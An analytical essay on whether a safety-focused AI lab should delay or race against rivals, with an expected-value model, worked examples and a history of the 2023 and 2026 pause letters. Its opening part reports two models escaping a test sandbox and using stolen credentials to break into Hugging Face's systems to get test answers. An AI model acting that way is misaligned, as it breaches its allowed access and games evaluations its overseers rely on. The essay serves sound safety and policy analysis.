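# Whether a safety-focused AI lab should speed up or slow down when its rivals are less careful

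## The choice a careful lab faces

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and leaders of all three have warned that AI could do catastrophic harm. A lab that believes this and builds AI anyway has to decide how fast to go while its rivals are building it too.

Suppose a careful lab has a six-month lead, meaning its nearest rival would need six months to reach the lab's current capability. The lab has just finished a model that it does not fully trust. In tests, the model did things nobody had asked for. The researchers trained the behaviour away, but they cannot tell whether they removed its cause or only taught the model to behave well in tests, and they think it would take about four months to find out. The rival tests less and is catching up. The lab can release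 the model, use it to help build the next one and stay ahead. Or it can use some of its lead for safety work instead of further capability gains, and end up perhaps two months ahead instead of six.

Real cases come close to this. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says US companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

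The first of two dangers the lab must weigh is a catastrophe from its own system, which could come from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, or from misuse, where a person uses an obedient model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Misalignment has already caused harm. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The damage was small, but a more capable model with the same tendencies could do much more damage.

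The other danger is that a reckless or hostile developer gets the same technology first. A reckless developer may lose control of its system and cause an accident that harms everyone, including the careful lab. A hostile developer may keep control of its system and use it against others. This difference matters even when publishing safety research, because the methods that make a reckless rival less dangerous may also help a hostile one build a weapon it can control.

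### Who the rival is

The easiest rival to deal with is another company in the same country. It answers to the same courts and regulators as the careful lab, so a law can bind both equally. A lab that faced only such rivals would have good reason to seek a common rule, since a rule that slowed everyone equally would not make it fall behind.

A rival that develops open-weight models is a harder case. It publishes the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone can then download the model, run it and remove its safeguards. No one can recall the files afterwards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US labs and policymakers fear Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any company or government. If a careful lab withholds a dangerous capability, the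 protection lasts only until an open model has the same capability. The best use of that time may be outside the lab, repairing the software that such a model could attack.

A hostile government can demand the models of a company under its control, even if the company's own engineers just want customers and money. The leader's domestic laws don't apply to such a company, but it can be denied chips, the machines that make chips, and access to the leader's own work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the cycling term "drafting" for the way a follower moves faster in the leader's wake. The follower may train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), copy efficiency gains the leader has proven, or steal secrets. A lab can therefore defend its lead over this kind of rival by guarding its work as well as by going faster. Amodei has called for a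 crackdown on large-scale distillation, though Anthropic denies ever having advocated a ban on open weights (statement quoted in Willison 2026).

In a state project, the government directs the work, possibly in secret and for military ends. Customers and recruits can't influence it. Axios reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the present race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Only another state can deter such a project or bargain with it, and a bargain is of little use unless each side can check that the other is keeping it. Losing to a state project would also be worse than losing to any other rival, which makes this the hardest case for a lab inclined to slow down.

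### What "slowing down" can mean

People who argue about slowing down often have different measures in mind, and some cost far more lead than others.

A halt stops the training of more capable models. A lab that halts alone loses up to a month of its lead for every month it waits. The loss may be smaller if a rival had been copying its work, because the rival now has less to copy. If everyone halts, no lab falls behind, so the best-known proposals call for a joint halt. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes one from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, under which the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years. Other proposals, such as *Coordinated Pausing*, tie the halt to test results. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs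 should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. However, the statement they endorsed does not mention rivals, which are what make the decision difficult.

Pacing means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. The think tank IFP calls the term vague and proposes its own version, in which policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing capabilities. IFP adds that AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today.

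ChinaTalk discusses a blunter option, restricting inputs or methods. The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A lab that gives up compute loses less of its lead than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took. If the multiple were ten, for illustration, a lab that trained with half the compute would fall about 0.3 of a step short (log₁₀ 2). The loss could still grow over time, since the lab also needs compute for its experiments.

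Delaying a training run sets a lab back surprisingly little. Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the median result, dangerous capabilities would arrive two or three days later, so long as the lab's other research continued in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly understates this effect.

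Limits on internal use slow a lab more because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models write more than 80% of its code, and a lab that works this way loses research speed whenever it keeps its newest model from its own researchers. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait before each new model is allowed to help build the next would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the lab observes the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Even so, the 14-day wait is only a third of six weeks but causes several times as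 much delay, because it recurs with every model.

A release delay holds a finished model back from the public while development continues inside the lab. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, since capabilities keep growing at the same speed. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports that in February 2025 Amodei delayed the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week of tests because members of Anthropic's safety team feared it could help someone make biological weapons. The tests found the model less capable than they had feared. Longer delays can reduce a lab's lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei's admission that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

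A lab can lead its rivals both in what it has built and in what it has on the market, so that admission doesn't necessarily contradict ChinaTalk. Delaying a release uses up the market lead but mostly preserves the lead in what the lab has built. It may even lengthen that lead over a rival that learns from released models, because the rival has fewer new ones to learn from. But a release delay doesn't prevent harm from models a lab runs internally. It would not have stopped one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, an internal research system that OpenAI never meant to release.

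### What a lab can decide alone

A lab can set its own training schedule, hold back its models, move staff to safety work, guard its weights and let outsiders inspect what it does, but these steps don't bind its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to outside inspection, by evaluators with employee-like access, without waiting for anyone else.

Competition law is an obstacle to agreements between labs, because it exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier labs to work together on pacing. Their call gives the companies no legal protection if they answer it, and companies cannot exempt themselves from the law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier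 Lab Employee Open Letter*, named antitrust among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Amodei likewise says that some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

They also cannot make a reluctant competitor comply. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants regulators to be able to block releases, training runs and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk, because a single non-compliant company could endanger the public.

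In dealing with foreign rivals, the lab depends almost entirely on its government. Only a state can restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, or negotiate a treaty and inspect the other side's compliance. IFP recommends that the United States tighten export controls while using its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A careful lab's lobbying is therefore part of its safety strategy. Amodei, for example, backs three export-control bills, which thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

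### From OpenAI's founding to the letters of 2023 and 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, said they wanted to advance AI for the benefit of humanity without needing to make a financial return. They were also motivated partly by unease at Google's dominance of the field. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts that Amodei worked at OpenAI on GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT grew, and then left to co-found Anthropic, which started in 2021. Lawfare reports that he feared OpenAI was not taking the downsides of AI seriously enough. Anthropic calls its existence a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

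The careful lab's dilemma is therefore older than the present race, which careful labs helped to create. Both companies entered because they distrusted whoever was ahead, and each entry added a competitor. Amodei (2026) partly concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that a leading company can more forcefully pull the others towards better practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

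The first widely noticed demand to stop came from outside the labs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and if the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. The signatories wanted to stop the race to ever larger models, not AI development in general. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, and the institute's newsletter named the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories,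 but no frontier lab paused.

The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign it. On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir saved a list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The total soon reached 1,324, according to Willison. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

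The signatories asked for much less than the 2023 signatories had. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that Washington support international work on the technical and political tools needed to pace the whole field. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but did want the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it.

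That modesty helped attract signatures, but it also drew criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, accused the signatories of understating the danger, while thezvi thought they had gone about as far as they could without losing names. Support also varied by company. Andrew Trask, whose count thezvi reproduces, found 546 signatories at Anthropic, or 9.8% of its staff by LinkedIn's figures, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Musk's company, xAI, was the only conspicuous absence.

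## The decision as a calculation

The 2026 letter says that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone. A careful lab might still do better by slowing down alone, if a month's delay makes its own system safer by enough to outweigh the greater chance that a rival gets there first. The lab has to weigh two dangers, which *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes as going too fast and going too slow, and both fit into one formula.

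The formula needs some simplifying. Suppose the rival carries on exactly as before, whatever the careful lab does. (Real rivals may react, which can change the answer.) Suppose also that the race has one winner, the first developer to build AI so powerful that everything then depends on whether that system is safe and who controls it. The lab's decision then involves five quantities:

- t is the number of months for which the careful lab delays.
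- p(t) is the chance that the lab is still first after a delay of t months. It falls as t grows.
- r(t) is the chance that the lab's own system causes a catastrophe, given that the lab is first. It also falls, if the lab uses the time well.
- q is the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe, given that the rival is first.
- v is the value of a safe win by the rival, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as 0 and the careful lab's own safe win counts as 1.

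The expected value of a delay is

V = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)v

The lab wins safely with probability p(1 − r), which counts in full. The rival wins safely with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), which counts for only v. Catastrophes add nothing. Differentiating with respect to t gives V′ = −pr′ + p′[(1 − r) − (1 − q)v]. Since p and r both fall over time, V keeps rising, and the lab should keep delaying, as long as

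p × (monthly fall in r) > (monthly fall in p) × [(1 − r) − (1 − q)v]

The left-hand side is the expected benefit of taking another month. The lab's system becomes a little safer, but this helps only if the lab is still first, so the gain is multiplied by p. The right-hand side is the expected loss from taking that month. The chance of coming second rises a little, and coming second replaces the lab's own prospects, 1 − r, with the rival's, (1 − q)v. The difference between those prospects, in the square brackets, is how much is at stake in the race.

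Much of the disagreement about slowing down concerns the stake. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports an objection from the blogger Scott Alexander that slowing AI would mostly slow the United States and leave the outcome to the competence of people elsewhere. In the formula, this is a worry that q is high. The stake can also be negative, because (1 − q)v is larger than 1 − r if the rival is much more careful than the lab and would use the technology about as well. In that case the lab should slow down even if it is sure to lose.

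Governments would need the same quantities. In the scenario *The scramble*, a US president calls an emergency meeting about advanced AI and asks how dangerous it is to go ahead without pacing, how much time the country needs, and how big its lead over China is. The answers would give him r and p, but to decide he would also need some view of q and v.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the terms work together. Suppose the lab's risk is r(t) = 0.5e^(−t/6). It starts at 50%, and each month of delay removes about 15% of the remaining risk, so the risk halves roughly every four months and early months reduce it more than later ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes the same general shape, with safety improving at a diminishing rate as research time grows. Suppose too that the lab doesn't know its exact lead and thinks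 any length from 0 to 12 months is equally likely. Each month of delay then lowers its chance of being first by about 8 percentage points, so p(t) = 1 − t/12.

A hostile rival might have q = 0.6 and v = 0.3, which makes its win worth 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. A domestic company that the lab considers somewhat careless but decent might have q = 0.5 and v = 0.9, which makes its win worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

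Against the hostile rival, the lab gains 0.083 per month at the start of the delay (1 × 0.5/6) and loses 0.032 (0.38/12), so it should wait. By month four it gains 0.029 per month and loses 0.052, so it has waited too long. The gain equals the loss when e^(−t/6)(3 − t/6) = 2[1 − (1 − q)v]. Solving this numerically gives a best delay of about 2.4 months against the hostile rival and about 4.4 months against the domestic one.

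| Months of delay | Chance of being first | Risk if first | Expected value, hostile rival | Expected value, domestic rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4.4 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

The lab should accept a one-in-five chance of losing the race, even against the hostile rival. It doesn't need to get the timing exactly right, since stopping a month early or late makes the outcome worse by less than one percentage point. But any delay of more than about 5.2 months is worse than no delay at all.

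The result depends heavily on how quickly delay makes the lab's system safer. If the risk fell half as fast, the best delay against the hostile rival would be about one month. If the risk took more than eleven months to halve, the lab shouldn't delay at all. This rate is also the least well-known number in the calculation. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In his scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the monthly danger in 2.9 months. He fitted that figure to illustrative numbers in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where risk limits cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

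Delay also adds risk if the lab keeps running a model it doesn't trust. Gan separates the risk of advancing to a stronger model from the risk of keeping existing models in use, which grows every month. The r in the formula has to include this second risk, so r falls only if the lab learns enough about safety during the delay to outweigh it.

### When the lab knows how far ahead it is

In the example, even a short delay could lose the lab its lead, because the lead might be close to zero. If the lab instead knew that it was exactly six months ahead, p would stay at 1 for six months and then drop to 0. Until then, waiting would not put the lead at risk, so the right-hand side of the rule would be zero and any improvement in safety would justify waiting. The lab should therefore delay for just under six months, which would lower its risk to 18% and raise the expected value to 0.82.

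Information about rivals is therefore very valuable. If the lead could be anything from 0 to 12 months but the lab always learned its length in advance, the expected value would average 0.78, compared with 0.56 for the lab that has to guess against the hostile rival.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes Amodei's limit on pacing. It works like the rule for a known lead, because it says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, unpaced Chinese projects will pull ahead. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody she spoke to had a clear answer. Without one, a lab can't treat its lead as an allowance that is safe to use up, because every month it uses carries some chance of losing the race.

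Even a lab that knew how far ahead it was might want to keep some of its lead. In the formula, finishing a day ahead is as good as finishing a year ahead, but a lab with only a day's lead can't stop again if it discovers a new problem.

### Drafting

So far, each month of delay has shortened the lab's lead by a month. The lead shrinks less if the rival is drafting, because the rival slows down too. Let f be the fraction of a month that the rival is delayed for each month the leader delays. After t months of delay, the lab has lost (1 − f)t months of its lead. If f is 0, the rival doesn't depend on the leader and the earlier results stand. If f is 1, the rival slows down as much as the leader does, and the lead stays the same.

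If f is one half, the chance of being first in the example falls by 1/24 each month instead of 1/12. The best delay rises from 2.4 months to about 5.1 against the hostile rival, and from 4.4 to about 7.4 against the domestic one.

A value of one half matches the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), where the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that halted. A twelve-month halt therefore uses up six months of lead, which makes f one half on average. The six and twelve months are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, but Gan's model shows how the two could differ. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by absorbing a fixed share δ of the gap G between itself and the leader each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months. As the gap narrows, there is less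 to absorb, and by the end the follower relies almost entirely on its own research.

Treating f as constant is a simplification, and it understates how much the leader loses from a short delay. When the leader halts, the follower can still learn from all the work that put the leader ahead and moves as fast as before, so f starts near zero. It rises only as the gap closes. A lab planning a two-month halt shouldn't count on getting one of those months back.

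A leader that slows down without halting can do better. Gan shows that the follower never overtakes as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. Copying can bring the follower close to the leader but not past it.

The value of f also depends on what the leader delays. ChinaTalk gives an example in which following US labs is worth about six months of progress to Chinese labs. If US labs hold their models back for an extra six months, the Chinese labs lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. That would put f close to 1 for a rival that learns mainly from released models. A rival that steals unreleased work would lose much less from a release delay, although it would have less to steal if the leader stopped making progress.

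### Speeding up

The same rule applies in reverse to speeding up. Cutting a month from the schedule raises both p and r, and is worth doing when the rise in p times the stake is greater than p times the rise in r. A lab that is certain to be first can't gain anything this way, because its p is already 1.

A lab that may already be behind can gain from speeding up. With the same invented figures for risk, and assuming each month saved adds a twelfth to the lab's chance of being first, the lab should speed up only if that chance is below 38% against the hostile rival, or below 5% against the domestic one. Labs that are losing have the most reason to cut corners, since they have little chance of putting a safe system to use unless they catch up.

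*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post written with help from the researcher Nuño Sempere, reaches the same rule for a lab that divides a fixed budget between safety and capabilities. The lab should move money to capabilities only if the percentage fall in its chance of producing a safe system, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, is smaller than the share of expected value it would lose if its rival won. Dividing both sides of the rule above by p(1 − r) gives this inequality.

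The post also considers a reckless rival that is likely to win. The lab can match the rival's spending on capabilities and get an even chance of winning, but its system will then be as unsafe as the rival's. A reader corrected an algebraic mistake in the post's original answer, and the author accepted the correction. In the corrected answer, a lab that values a safe win by the rival as highly as its own should shift money towards capabilities only when its chance of winning is below one in four. This threshold doesn't depend on how reckless the rival is, because a more reckless rival is worse to lose to but also worse to imitate, and the two effects cancel.

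### Why fear of misuse favours racing and fear of misalignment favours delay

People who accept the rule can still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about the numbers that go into it.

Someone who mainly fears misuse expects developers to keep control of their systems and worries about which developer it will be. This person would set r, q and v low. With r and q at 10%, v at 0, and the same lead and rate of safety progress as before, a month's delay gains 0.017 but loses 0.075, so the lab shouldn't wait at all. Someone who mainly fears misalignment thinks that any developer may lose control, and cares less about which one it is. If r and q are both 80% and v is 0.9, the first month of delay gains 0.133 and loses only 0.002, and the best delay is a little over four and a half months.

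Misuse and misalignment also need different remedies. A lab can limit misuse by controlling who has access to a model, so a lab that fears misuse and trusts itself can race in private while releasing very little. It may want to hurry, so that it has a powerful defensive system before weaker models help many people build weapons. Access controls help much less with misalignment, because the danger comes from the model itself. Finding out why a model misbehaves takes time, and a lab in a hurry will be tempted to train away the misbehavior without fixing its cause.

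Fear of misalignment favours delay when the lab thinks its own system is dangerous and expects more time to help. But a lab that is fairly confident in its own methods and expects its rival to lose control has a moderate r and a very high q. The stake is then large, so the lab has a reason to race even if the rival means no harm.

Worrying about only one of these dangers is hard to justify. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, and that well-aligned AI could be too because it would do what a malicious user wanted. They think some approaches to alignment could avoid making misuse easier. A lab using one of them could reduce r without making its model easier to misuse if someone stole it.

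### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that once one side finishes, nothing its rival does matters. Gan's simulations show how much this assumption can affect the result. If both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of global catastrophe is 7% when the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by stopping the other's programme, and 79% when the other country carries on to the end. If winning doesn't make the rival safe, being first is worth less and the case for hurrying is weaker. Political arguments often favour hurrying anyway. Chuck Schumer, then Senate minority leader, warned that if America falls behind on AI it will fall behind everywhere, according to a Lawfare article that rejects the idea of a race that must be won at all costs.

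The race may also have no finish line. A reader of *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* suggested that AI development is more like a game with hundreds of rounds, each of which gives labs money and power according to how much they have invested in capabilities. A lab that slowed down would have less to spend in every later round, including on safety, so the formula could understate the harm of a month's delay.

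Waiting can do harm even if no rival overtakes the lab. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people alive now, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If the formula also subtracted 0.01, on the scale from 0 to 1, for each month of waiting, the best delay against the hostile rival would fall from 2.4 months to 1.8. The right amount to subtract depends on whose interests count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

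Most labs have several rivals. If the careful lab faced two hostile ones, each independently between 0 and 12 months behind, it would have to stay ahead of both, and its best delay would shrink from 2.4 months to less than three weeks. More competitors don't always make delay less attractive, though, because losing is less of a disaster if one of the likely winners is another careful lab.

The formula also treats carefulness as a fixed trait, but labs change under pressure. thezvi argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. If a lab uses a delay to work on capabilities, r may not fall. A lab may also be wrong about which developer is careful. If two labs each believe that they are careful and the other is reckless, the formula will give both a large stake, and both will hurry.

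The lab has a similar conflict of interest over v, because it profits from being first and a low v makes hurrying look like a duty. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic writes that democracies must lead in AI and describes a Chinese lead as an authoritarian triumph, which implies a low v. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of asserting such beliefs without showing that they are true. With q left at 0.6, raising v from 0.3 to 0.9 lengthens the best delay from 2.4 months to 3.7. Because v affects the answer and the lab has a stake in it, there is reason to have someone else choose the number.

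Finally, v can be negative if a rival that kept control of its AI would do something worse than the catastrophe the lab is trying to avoid. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks this is plausible when the catastrophe is an AI takeover, because future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. He calls the note rough and says he isn't confident in it. In the comments, a reader replied that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation, which would make v low but still positive.

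If v were −0.5, the best delay against the hostile rival would be about one month. The sign of v also determines whether the lab should share safety methods with its rival, since lowering q makes losing less bad only if v is positive.

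## The case for staying ahead of less careful rivals

A lab races for the sake of safety when it thinks a rival's win would be much worse than its own. That judgement rests on four premises: that someone will build powerful AI whatever any one lab does, that it matters a great deal who builds it first, that a lab at the frontier can make the whole field safer in ways a lab further back cannot, and that a careful lab will stay careful under pressure. Anthropic and Amodei have defended all four in writing, and each premise has met a serious objection.

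### Someone will build it anyway

The method for building powerful AI is publicly known, and any company with enough chips and money can follow it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that in 2019, several people who later founded the company worked out scaling laws, which showed that developers could make a model predictably smarter by enlarging it and training it on more data. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He thinks even a joint halt by every company in the democratic world would fail, because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop.

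The case for staying ahead depends heavily on how close behind the less careful rivals are. In a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considered why people worried about AI didn't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He answered that a shaming campaign would mostly hurt the companies "most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. Safety researchers might also lose the funding and the access to new models that the careful companies gave them. Alexander asked whether his readers would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

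He made the dates up, and he admitted that a longer gap could change the answer. To see why, suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a careless lab runs twice the risk of a careful one using the same safety methods, and that the field's research halves everyone's risk every ten years. Four more years of research would cut the risk by about a quarter, so Facebook in 2044 would still be about one and a half times as dangerous as OpenAI in 2040. Thirty more years would cut the risk by seven-eighths, leaving the careless lab with a quarter of the risk that the careful one ran thirty years earlier. The break-even gap is the time research takes to halve the risk, which is ten years in this example. When rivals are only months behind, slowing the careful labs backfires unless safety research can halve the risk in months.

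Careful labs have also helped make the premise true, since OpenAI and Anthropic each added a competitor. Even DeepMind, which came before them, had safety-minded founders. Shane Legg wrote his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and Demis Hassabis has said that the best course might be to pause as superintelligence gets close. Alexander guesses that DeepMind hoped to gather the field's talent under leaders who could then take their time checking things. Each later lab could truthfully say that others were building the technology anyway, and each gave the next founder more reason to say so. In *Anthropic*, a note on *Core views*, Matuschak complains that the company never discussed how its actions would affect other labs.

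Amodei has since accepted that leading the field speeds it up. But this objection is stronger against founding a careful lab than against keeping one open. If Anthropic closed, the rivals it had spurred on would remain, and many of its researchers would presumably join them. A lab that stays open can still choose, however, whether to keep advancing the state of the art.

### Why it matters who is first

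Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for its use. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that need. Anthropic also considers what would have happened if a Chinese lab had developed Mythos Preview first, giving the Chinese Communist Party first use of a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself.

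Amodei adds that the leader may pull further ahead, since each generation of AI helps build the next. He compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice.

The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. When an American lab makes a large advance that year, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set the rules, and Washington has more leverage when it asks Beijing to cooperate on safety. In the other scenario, the loopholes have stayed open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap, adequate AI to much of the world.

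China doesn't have the best models in either scenario. Anthropic is partly afraid of a close race, whoever wins it, because companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. For the same reason, Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that worrying about a race and wanting to stay ahead "aren't really opposed".

Anthropic also describes the contest as continuing, with no finish line. This is in tension with Amodei's warning about a runaway leader, because if the contest continues, a country that starts slowly can recover, and being first matters less.

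The US government holds a simpler version of the premise. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Donald Trump said in Ireland in September 2026, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. But some of its officials define winning differently from Amodei. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, defined it as a world that runs on American technology, and the adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI a distraction.

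The difference leads to opposite policies on selling chips to China. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China into making its own. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The official version also leaves out the danger from America's own AI systems, so it gives no reason to use any of the lead for safety work.

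Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in 2024 in a widely read essay, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognise the importance of human-level AI, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund has more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

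The suspicion that warnings about an AI race serve the people who make them is not new. In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work) and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

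Transformer also disputes the claim that China is racing to build AGI. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise the computing power that a serious state project would need. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they are pursuing AGI, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

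The lobbying shows why the story spread so easily, but a company can profit from a true story as well as a false one. The evidence about China's intentions is more damaging, though it is mixed. Executives at DeepSeek and Alibaba have also declared AGI as a goal, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions exploring paths to it. Anthropic could reply that it fears what a surveillance state would do with powerful models, whatever its reasons for building them. That reply preserves the case for keeping ahead of China but weakens the case for hurrying. If Beijing isn't sprinting towards AGI, American labs have more time than they claim. (Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic, which makes its criticism of Amodei more credible, if anything.)

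In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. That question is hard for anyone who races out of concern for safety, because the more decisive they expect AI to be, the less sure they can be that the winner could control it.

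Exaggerating the prize for winning can make it harder for rivals to agree to a pause. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. In the model, raising the winner's advantage to its maximum shrinks the room for a rational agreement more than any other change. If leaders on both sides believe that the winner takes everything, neither will risk a pause that the other might break.

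### What a lab can do from the front

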